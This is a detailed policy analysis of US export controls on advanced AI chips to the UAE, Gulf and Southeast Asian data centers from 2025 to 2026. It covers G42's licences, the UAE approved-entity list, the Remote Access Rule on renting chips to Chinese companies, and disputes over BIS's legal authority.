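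The larger difference for G42 was in how it could use the chips. Under the January rule, a company with national status needed BIS's permission to train a model in the UAE using 10^26 operations. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 117,000 to 175,000 H100-equivalents could perform that many operations in 17 to 25 days. The 2025 licences may contain a similar permission requirement, but no public statement mentions one.

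The campus itself would have been very hard to fit within the 7% location cap. If American companies had owned all 5 gigawatts, and their chips everywhere delivered the same performance per watt, they would have needed a combined worldwide fleet of:

5 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 71 gigawatts

At least half of that, about 36 gigawatts, had to be in the United States. In The National (2025), Lennart Heim of RAND estimated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other major AI project announced by then. At the same ratio of chips to power, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 100,000 chips. Under the cap, a single American owner with a worldwide fleet of about 2.9 gigawatts could have installed all of them. The cap would therefore have restricted the later stages of the campus much more than the first.

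The matching condition also required much less computing power in the United States than the cap did. The January rule required an American company to have at least seven chips in the United States for every one it placed in the UAE. The White House's condition required only one unit of capacity in the United States for each unit in the UAE, and an Emirati investor could own the US capacity. A country could meet that condition while holding a much larger share of the world's computing power than BIS had been willing to accept in January.

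### The case for the deal

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who helped negotiate the agreement, argued that it would keep China out of the Gulf. He said the Biden administration's limits had pushed countries there towards Chinese suppliers. According to NDTV, he also said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE. This would give Washington more influence than it had over the Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement of 2024, because BIS could act directly against companies that depend on it for chips in many countries.

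Sacks thought fears of smuggling were exaggerated. In The National (2025), he said the United States could "send an inspector to a data centre and they can count the racks". This is a reasonable answer to the risk that someone removes large numbers of chips, as long as the inspector can visit and has an accurate list of deliveries. But counting racks would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting them.

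Supporters could also argue that the UAE's continuing need for licences gave Washington leverage, as it had over G42 in 2024. The small first approval for G42 supports this argument, since BIS held back most of the company's reported share. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Middle East Institute treated the November approvals as a useful regulatory precedent for working with other countries on AI.

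### The case against it

John Moolenaar, who had questioned the Microsoft–G42 deal the year before, called for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" before any further agreements. Hawkins and colleagues reported that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would break completely with China. It was also unclear whether the administration would stop Chinese companies from training models in the UAE's new data centers. On 13 May, BIS had warned suppliers about such training, but a warning is weaker than a ban written into the agreement.

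Some Trump administration officials shared these concerns. They told Bloomberg, in the report that NDTV carried, that the agreement lacked detailed enough security conditions. The administration had at one point planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year, and some officials felt it had received too little in return for raising the figure to 500,000, especially on matters related to China.

Officials also disagreed about how much competition Huawei posed. Huawei was offering customers in the UAE a few thousand older Ascend 910B chips and remote access to better ones in China, but had won little business. Sacks and others thought this was a reason to move quickly. Other officials thought it showed that Huawei could not supply much, so the UAE had few alternatives and Washington could have asked for stricter terms. The second view seems stronger on the evidence of 2025, though Huawei's supply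 could have improved over the years the campus would take to build.

The matching condition also gave critics reason to worry, because officials who consider investment when deciding on licences may accept weaker safeguards in exchange for more money. It would also be harder to refuse chips after a security breach, because the UAE could respond by delaying data centers in the United States. Supporters could reply that investment makes the UAE more dependent on American goodwill, because Washington could freeze the assets that UAE funds would own. The condition therefore gives both governments leverage, but only the American government has to choose between enforcing its security terms and attracting the investment.

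### The president's family and Emirati investors

The agreement also drew accusations of a conflict of interest because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, had business dealings with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company part-owned by the Trump family. Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026) reported that Tahnoun's representatives had agreed with Eric Trump, the president's son, to buy 49% of the company for $500 million shortly before Donald Trump took office in January 2025. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the purchase, about a year later.

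In a second transaction, in the weeks before the chip agreement, MGX said it would use a digital token issued by World Liberty to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ABC News's report for Good Morning America. MGX is an investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs. Business Standard's *A tale of two deals*, summarising a New York Times investigation, said the dealings had worried some of Trump's own staff. The investigation also examined the role of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, whose son Zach announced the token transaction. Fortune (2026) noted that a senior G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, was listed as an adviser to World Liberty.

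Several Democratic senators described the investment as corruption. World Liberty told Fortune that any claim linking it to the administration's decisions on chips was "100% false". A White House spokeswoman said the president's children managed his assets in a trust and that there were no conflicts of interest. Trump said he did not know about the investment. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a World Liberty spokesman said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had played any part in the investment, and that neither had been involved in the company since taking office.

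These reports show that people who stood to gain from the chip licences were also paying a company partly owned by the president's family, but not that the payments influenced a licence. The administration had other reasons to make the agreement, including the promised investment and a wish to keep Huawei out of the Gulf. Records of the negotiations and of any objections by BIS or the Defense Department would be better evidence, but much of that material is not public because licensing is confidential.

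## From licences to a list of approved companies, January to July 2026

At the start of 2026, BIS was still deciding licences for chip shipments to the Gulf case by case. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced, and nothing had replaced it. In February the Commerce Department circulated a draft of a new worldwide rule, but withdrew it on 13 March. In July it let the largest data center operators in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence.

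### The draft of February 2026

The draft tied the amount of scrutiny to the number of chips. Purchases of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300s would have faced only a light review. A medium-sized site would have needed advance authorisation and an on-site inspection. For 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government would have had to give assurances and invest in the United States.

These thresholds roughly separate ordinary business use from large-scale training. If each GB300 has the computing power of 3.3 to 5 H100s, as the reports on G42's share implied, 1,000 of them running at 40% of peak speed would need between 19 months and two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 200,000 could do it in three to five days. The 35,000 chips that BIS approved for G42 in November 2025 would have fallen in the middle band, so the site would have needed an inspection, but the UAE would not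 have had to give assurances.

The draft would have restored several things that BIS gave up when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials would again have had a published scale for how closely to review a buyer, and the largest projects would again have needed a promise from the host government. The draft would have routinely required on-site inspection of medium sites, whereas the January 2025 rule mostly gave BIS a right to inspect. The investment requirement came from the UAE deal and shared its drawback of mixing security decisions with money. The known terms did not restore the requirement that approved companies get permission to train a controlled model outside the allied group.

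No later draft took its place. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and was working on other rules.

### The guidance of 31 May

In the spring, BIS had to fix a problem caused by leaving an unenforced rule in the regulations. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), sending advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country had required a licence since 17 November 2023, wherever the recipient was located. The requirement, in the end-user part of the EAR, covered the strongest chips (3A090.a) and a weaker category (3A090.b).

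The AI Diffusion Rule then moved the licence requirement for the strongest chips into a new worldwide one, which BIS announced four months later it would not enforce. An exporter could reasonably ask whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could now buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, even though it still clearly needed one for weaker chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirms that questions from industry prompted the guidance.

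BIS answered that the subsidiary had needed a licence all along. The promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not cover this requirement, because the requirement was older than the rule. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the same applied to servers and other equipment containing the strongest chips.

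This is a sensible reading of what BIS had intended, but exporters had gone a year without it. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said the delay might have let the most advanced American chips reach companies headquartered in China. The guidance did little about any chips that had already arrived, since BIS allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using and servicing their machines for the time being. It also covered only the supply of hardware, so it did not apply to a Chinese company that rented time on somebody else's chips in Malaysia.

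### How the UAE rule works

The UAE rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July 2026, and the Federal Register published it four days later (91 FR 43034). BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, and added it to A:5, the group of close partners.

For chips, that change alone would have ended the licence requirement for most buyers in the UAE, because BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS therefore said it would still enforce the rule's worldwide requirement in the UAE for the strongest chips, including Nvidia's best, although the administration had promised to rescind the rule 14 months earlier. For weaker chips, BIS amended the regulations to name the UAE.

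The licence requirement does not apply if the "ultimate consignee" and all end users are on the approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, and an end user is a party abroad that receives and uses them. Purchasers and intermediaries do not need to be listed, as Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* points out, so an unlisted company could finance or handle a shipment to a listed one.

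The list also controls who may use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for sensitive military and dual-use goods.

| Party in the UAE | Chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud business | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |
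| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | – |
| Any other company, including Anthropic | No | No | – |

Anthropic is the most obvious omission from the list among large American AI developers. BIS did not explain how it chose the eight companies. Anthropic would need a licence, or a place on the list, to install its own chips in the UAE. It might need neither to rent chips there from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The rule does not say whether a tenant who uses a machine over the internet counts as an end user. Under the ordinary definition, the tenant probably doesn't, because it never receives the machine.

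The approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees. It is therefore unclear whether it covers Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which was Cerebras's largest customer in 2025 and is not named on the list. If BIS does not regard the university as a government agency, Cerebras still needs licences, with their security conditions, to supply it, but needs no licence to supply G42.

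### The deadline for G42 and Core42

BIS gave the two Emirati companies 270 days, until 6 April 2027, to "become U.S. companies". In the introduction to the rule, it said that if they fail, they will have to apply to stay on the list. But under the regulation itself, the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Read literally, this means G42 could become a U.S. company and still lose its place if BIS did nothing.

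Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define a US company. Under the loosest interpretation, G42 could register a holding company in Delaware and leave Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed in control. A stricter test might require a US headquarters or majority American ownership. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan a company owned mostly by US investors, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times.

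If G42 had American owners and managers, US courts would have jurisdiction over them, and the US government could fine the company or freeze its assets. Changing only G42's registration would bring some of the same legal duties but would do much less to change who decides which customers it serves.

Until the deadline, G42 has strong reasons to avoid a scandal and to order as many chips as it can. The regulation sets no limit on quantity and does not specify what happens to chips that arrive before the approval lapses. G42 would presumably keep them and need licences only for further chips.

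### Who decides on new names

Other companies can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant.

An ordinary licence application has a 90-day limit, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can all review it. Under the new procedure only State keeps a formal role, although the national security adviser could consult the other two. Losing Defense's and Energy's formal review is significant for decisions about computing power that may serve military purposes. It also matters for AI safety, because the Department of Energy's laboratories have much of the government's expertise on nuclear weapons and could judge whether a model might help someone build one.

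The decision also covers far more than an ordinary licence, which permits only a stated quantity for stated uses. A place on the list permits any quantity for any lawful use, yet BIS has cut the time for this decision by at least half.

BIS gave few criteria for approval. For STA, it said it would weigh national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the applicant's record and ability to comply, but it did not state a separate test for chips. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the procedure "undefined". The Secretary decides the scope of an approval, but the regulation describes scope only as a choice between chips, STA or both. It does not mention security standards, reporting requirements or limits on customers.

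### Where no licence is needed

Since 2023, BIS had used licences, including Microsoft's and G42's, to set security terms for Gulf data centers. Once a company can receive chips without a licence, BIS has no licence to attach such terms to. It also loses the application, which would have required the buyer to describe the chips, their use and their users.

A licence exception could have kept some of this control. STA, for example, has detailed requirements for certification, notification and record-keeping, according to Morgan Lewis. BIS said the American companies could use STA to bring in security equipment such as thermal cameras for their data centers. A listed company may therefore face more formal terms for thermal cameras than for chips.

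The change probably also released the companies from earlier licence conditions, because under Part 750 these generally lapse when the goods stop needing a licence. This would apply to the GB300s G42 had already received and to Microsoft's chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says only a first batch had reached G42 before July, so the number of chips involved may be small. Its larger point is that the limits on Chinese companies' remote access to UAE data centers were licence conditions, so they ended with the licences.

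Because licensing is confidential, it is impossible to be sure. The government may have obtained separate written promises from G42 or Microsoft, and the 2024 assurance agreement does not depend on a licence. But if, for example, G42 stopped logging what its customers did, BIS could no longer fine it for breaking a licence condition.

Saudi Arabia, by contrast, stayed in Country Group D:4, so Humain, which got the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025, still needs licences and has to meet whatever conditions BIS put in them.

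### What remains, and whether it reaches a training run

BIS can take a company off the list, and could do so quickly because Congress exempted export control rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. But an entry on the list has no conditions that BIS could tighten. If Microsoft trained a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi, BIS would have to choose between leaving the company alone and cutting off its supply of chips in the UAE, which would also affect Microsoft's other customers there. Removal would not affect the machines already in place unless BIS also found a violation. The regulation does not state any grounds for removal, so a company cannot tell what conduct would lead to it.

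BIS said expressly that the controls on end use and end users still apply to everyone on the list. A listed company cannot pass its chips to an unlisted one in the UAE, or send them on to China, without permission. The most relevant control on training is the May 2025 policy on models for companies based in China or other embargoed countries. According to Covington, a licence may be necessary if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that such a model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The policy also covers Americans who support such training through a contract or a job.

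BIS can also act against a foreign company that has broken no export rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, training models for a company from an embargoed country may be enough to put the trainer on BIS's Entity List if the models could support such uses. Foreign parties on that list need a licence to receive American goods. Being listed would be a serious threat to G42, and it could happen without any shipment.

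The table applies these rules to several training runs in Abu Dhabi, as they stood between July and November 2026.

| Training run | What US export law required |
|---|---|
| Microsoft trains its own model on its own new chips | No licence and no conditions |
| G42 trains its own model | No licence for chips received by 6 April 2027 |
| Anthropic trains on chips it has installed itself | A licence for the chips, to which BIS could attach conditions |
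| Anthropic trains on chips rented from Amazon | Probably no licence |
| G42 trains a model for a Chinese company, knowing that it is for military intelligence | A licence |
| G42 trains a model for a Chinese company's ordinary business | Apparently no licence until the remote access rule of November |

Only the fifth run would have needed a licence because of the model's purpose. The third would have needed one because Anthropic was not on the list, a reason unrelated to how safely it trains models. BIS could still have used that licence to require tests or reports, but it could no longer do so for the companies with the most computing power in the country.

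The end-use controls also rely on the supplier asking questions, or on an investigation, to uncover the facts. On the day the UAE rule was published, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The bureau had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad and was asking for 65. At least one export control officer works in the UAE, but that office has more to find out for itself now that so many shipments no longer need a licence.

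The agreement between the two governments is the third means of control. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed its investment commitments, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure. It also cited a commitment to prevent the diversion and misuse of US technology. Under the agreement, the United States could raise a worrying training run with the UAE, which could order G42 to stop. But neither the published framework nor the press release gives the United States a right to information about training, and Just Security found no sign of new security commitments.

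According to The National (2026), Jacob Helberg of the State Department told a House committee in February 2026 that G42 had volunteered to use cryptographic tracking and to verify its end users. He said the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. If it works as he described, it could reveal more than occasional inspections would. However, being on the list does not oblige G42 to continue using it.

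### The administration's reasons

BIS presented the change mainly as a reward for an ally. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the UAE had supported Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, and its officials asked the White House directly for better treatment after the war began. BIS also pointed to more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and to the UAE's own trade controls.

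There is also a practical argument for the list. Licences for American cloud companies could take months, and officials had disagreed about the Gulf ones for more than a year. If the government already trusts Microsoft to run data centers in Virginia and Norway, a separate review of each shipment to its UAE sites may add little. This is a good argument for faster treatment of the eight American companies, but not for dropping the security conditions. BIS could have included standards for buildings, customers and model weights in the list, as it had done for approved data centers in January 2025. The argument is also weaker for G42, whose ties to China prompted much of the scrutiny.

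Military cooperation is a reason to trust the UAE's intentions towards the United States, but Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that it did not necessarily show that the UAE could keep a data center secure.

### Criticism

On the day of the announcement, Senator Warren called the decision a "corrupt deal" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) and asked Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. She connected the decision to Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial. The president's financial disclosures, released the month before, had shown that he received $263 million from the sale of that stake. Kessler told the House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's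 executives, and called the change one of the administration's most significant achievements.

Warren made a more detailed case in a letter to Lutnick on 5 August, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. She cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled career staff who warned that technology might reach China. She noted that the UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls, and that smugglers have long used it to move restricted goods to China and the Middle East. She asked whether Defense, Energy and State had analysed the risks, and whether anyone had studied the chance that China's military or intelligence agencies would gain access to G42's chips.

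Her point about the international groups is strongest for military and dual-use goods, which the UAE's move to A:5 made easier to export. Chip exports depend on the approved-entity list, which BIS could have adopted while leaving the UAE in D:4. For chips, the questions about G42 and the missing analysis matter more.

Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked similar questions in a letter on 19 August (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They also asked for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion. Without that text, outsiders cannot tell whether the UAE made promises that replace any of the old licence conditions.

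Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, quoted a former Commerce Department official as saying there would no longer be room for debate within the administration about companies like G42. Supporters might count that as a benefit because the debates had delayed shipments, but the debates also let officials worried about Chinese customers hold out for stricter terms.

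Just Security added that the rule encourages companies to build important infrastructure within range of Iranian missiles and drones. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March. Just Security estimated that, with a six-month construction delay, higher building costs and war insurance, a UAE data center would probably earn less than one in the United States. The war may therefore slow the arrival of chips that BIS no longer limits, and give Washington some time to reconsider. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the model for other Gulf countries and partners.

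### The list since July

On 26 August, BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) contained the same names and expiry date as in July. The November rule replaced the worldwide requirement BIS had relied on for the strongest chips with one that names the UAE. The exception for preapproved entities was still in place on 1 December, according to Holland & Knight.

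## The rule on remote access to chips, November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the Remote Access Rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It created the first general control on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies from data centers in other countries. It also added a licence requirement for five countries, formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, and made it harder for designers in some countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

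Chinese companies had found it easier to rent the best chips than to buy them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Operators there built data centers that supplied computing power to Chinese customers, apparently within the law as BIS then enforced it.

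BIS announced the rule on 15 November in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The release said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If they did, BIS may not have wanted the rule that it now has to interpret and enforce.

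### What section 744.24 requires

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if it knows the site provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another D:5 country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply unless BIS decides otherwise.

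The requirement covers every country except the United States. Chips installed there have not left the country, so there is no export to license, and National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from American sites. A provider could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia to a Chinese company without triggering section 744.24, but would need a licence to offer the same service in Norway.

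The threshold is low for a control on training. Only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or four of its GB300 racks, are enough to exceed it. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, so at 40% of peak speed the time needed to reach 10^26 operations would be:

10^26 ÷ (750,000 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 330 million seconds, or more than ten years

A customer just below the limit could train smaller models and fine-tune or run existing ones, but could not train a leading model from scratch in a useful time. The AI Diffusion Rule had let an ordinary buyer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence. WilmerHale expects more companies to reach the new limit than would have reached the old one.

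According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that all companies covered by the rule receive at a data center. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would therefore put the operator over the limit, even though none of them could do much alone.

BIS also adds together the processing performance of "linked data centers", meaning separate sites whose operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Abu Dhabi and another 500 in Riyadh. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence. If the sites run independently, the operator apparently doesn't need one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites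 consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

A Chinese company cannot avoid the control by having someone else rent the chips. In the introduction to the rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS extends the requirement to data centers whose customer is training models for a company based in a D:5 country, taking part in such training, or "providing SI models" to such a company. (BIS now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI", following an executive order.) A Singaporean developer that trained a model in Abu Dhabi under contract to a Chinese bank would be such a customer.

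BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The customer may use the computing power only for recommender systems, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. The exception will be difficult to police because the same chips can also be used to fine-tune language models.

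### What suppliers must find out

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS says a supplier that wants to show it did not know must obtain information about the data center's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The supplier must also be able to give that information to BIS.

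If the data center refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The presumption would apply even if local privacy law prevented the operator from identifying its tenants. BIS thus relies on chip suppliers to get information from operators it would struggle to question itself, but the accuracy of that information depends on what tenants tell the operators.

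Ownership checks matter because a Chinese company might spin off its foreign cloud business to escape the rule. BIS said it wanted to prevent companies from avoiding the rule this way. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control without ownership. Such control would be much harder for a supplier to detect.

A supplier also cannot rely on the *de minimis* rules, which normally exempt a foreign-made product from US control if it contains only a small share of American parts. And BIS can tell a particular company in writing that it needs a licence for specified items going to specified customers, whatever the company knew before.

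### Control over use, years after export

Section 744.24 can require a licence years after the chips left the supplier, because BIS treats a switch to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 5,000 H100s in 2027 to serve Norwegian banks. The supplier needs no licence. If the banks leave in 2030 and the operator rents 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese games company, the operator would need a licence for the new use. BIS requires a supplier that ships without a licence to tell the recipient about this duty, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

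A change in a tenant's ownership could have the same effect. If a Chinese company bought a Singaporean start-up that was renting 2,000 H100s, the operator would be supplying a Chinese-owned company without having done anything new. Operators will probably want contracts that require tenants to report such changes and let the operator cut off access.

The licence conditions in the UAE probably lapsed in July 2026, but section 744.24 applies to G42 and the American companies there regardless of their place on the approved-entity list. G42 therefore needs BIS's permission again to rent computing power to Chinese companies, though only above the rule's threshold. The rule does not restore any security or reporting conditions that the earlier licences may have contained.

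Operators that already served these customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Since BIS normally has up to 90 days to decide an application, an operator had to apply almost immediately to be sure of an answer in time. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. BIS seems to be relying mainly on the operators' need for more chips to make them comply, since it threatens to restrict future exports.

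### The five-country licence requirement

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. This requirement depends on the destination, not the use, so a Malaysian university buying one server of H100s would apparently need a licence even if all its users were Malaysian students. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider national security, foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work and how closely it cooperates with American enforcement.

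The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, among other measures, so Malaysia's government now has its own reason to look for smuggled chips.

No licence is necessary if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, each report must include:

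- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its classification and its TPP
- the quantity and the transaction date

These reports will show BIS how much computing power American companies are adding in each of the five countries, but not what the companies do with it.

Section 744.24 has no equivalent exemption for American operators. Microsoft can bring chips into its own data center in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The difference makes sense because an American cloud company has little reason to smuggle its own chips to China, but has an ordinary commercial reason to rent them to a Chinese customer.

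### What the rule repealed

The Remote Access Rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations:

- the worldwide licence requirement and the division of countries into tiers
- the validated end user programme for data centers, with its location caps and security conditions
- the control on model weights, and the related rule that extended it to weights produced abroad on American chips
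- the licence exceptions for the allied group and for low-volume purchases

The repeal changed little in practice, but it removed a legal risk. Before it, BIS could have revived the requirements by changing its enforcement policy, whereas now it would have to write a new rule. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which section 744.24 relies on to cover chips made in Taiwan.

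The repeal also means that renting out chips to train a model can be more tightly controlled than exporting the model's weights. If an American company trains a model in Virginia and sends the weights to an Emirati company, neither section 744.24 nor the repealed weights control now restricts the transfer. But a company that rents out chips in Abu Dhabi may need a licence if a developer uses them to train a model for a Chinese company.

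### An American company in Norway, Malaysia and the UAE

The table shows what an American company needs to train its own model on chips it owns. Norway's position follows from its being neither one of the five countries nor in a D group.

| | Norway | Malaysia | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the chips | No | No | No for the eight American companies on the approved-entity list; yes for others, such as Anthropic |
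| Regular reports of shipments | None | Monthly, by the supplier | None for listed companies; a licence could require them |
| Customer information for the supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of the model or reports on training | None | None | None, unless a licence requires them |

In Norway, the company can start training once it has satisfied its supplier that it is not providing the chips to Chinese companies. In Malaysia, it must also give the supplier the details for the monthly report. In the UAE, its position depends on whether BIS has put it on the list.

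The rule's effect is less certain when a data center rents out its chips. Suppose a Norwegian data center rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, and an American tenant wants more chips. Section 744.24 applies to hardware destined for the data center, so the supplier would apparently need a licence even though the new chips were for the American tenant. The American company might have to wait because of another tenant it didn't know about.

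According to National Law Review, the exemption for Malaysia is available if either the ultimate consignee or the end user is American. An American tenant of a Malaysian-owned data center could argue that it is the end user. BIS's wording elsewhere in the rule helps this argument, because it calls a company that rents most of a data center's computing power a "remote end user". But BIS's summary limits the exemption to chips "destined to" American companies, so a cautious supplier would ask BIS before relying on it. In the UAE, treating tenants as end users could hurt Anthropic. Amazon might then need a licence to import chips for Anthropic's use, because Anthropic is not on the list.

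The indirect-access test might also affect an American company that trains only for itself. If it rented 50,000 chips in Norway and then sold the finished model to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, it would be "providing SI models" to a customer of the kind BIS described. BIS may have meant to cover only training done for that customer, but the wording is broader. It is also unclear whether the whole training cluster would count towards the threshold, or only the chips that served that customer.

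### Does BIS have the authority?

For many years BIS advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The user sends data and gets back results, while the chips stay where they are.

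BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the Export Control Reform Act to remote access through cloud services. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale infers that BIS had thought it needed new legislation, and doubts that the Export Control Reform Act supports every part of the rule. BIS could answer that an agency may welcome a clearer statute without conceding that it lacks power under the current one, and that section 744.24 licenses the hardware, not the service.

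That answer supports some parts of the rule better than others. BIS has long restricted shipments because of what the buyer will do with the goods, so it has a strong case for requiring a licence for new chips going to a data center with large Chinese customers. Its case is weaker when an operator changes tenants, because the operator keeps the chips and the only new event is a service contract. Its case for the 90-day deadline looks weakest. An operator that continues to serve an existing customer has not moved the chips or changed their use, so it is hard to identify any transfer for BIS to license.

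Since October 2023, section 744.23 of the EAR has required a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" based in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS's most contentious claim is that this wording always covered chips sent to a data center elsewhere if such an entity was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement, as it now explains it, to report themselves.

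BIS interprets the older control as one that can apply where the new one does not. If a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center, it has 60% of the data center's total TPP, but its 9.5 million TPP is below the new threshold. Renting 1,000 H100s in a data center with 100,000 would put it above the new threshold with 1% of the total.

The wording partly supports BIS, since a supplier can send goods to one company for the benefit of another. But BIS's own conduct suggests a narrower meaning. If a licence had already been required whenever a Chinese company was the main user, BIS would have had good reason to say so in its May 2025 policy statement, where it treated training for such companies only as a red flag. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, an article by lawyers in National Law Review, had concluded that the end of the AI Diffusion Rule appeared to reopen the loophole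 for rented computing power.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data centers "contestable", and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes the position as retroactive. A supplier that sent chips to Malaysia in 2024 for a data center used mainly by Chinese customers might now face penalties for a shipment it had reason to think was lawful. It would also have to decide whether to report itself, which could reduce a penalty but would mean accepting an interpretation it might prefer to dispute.

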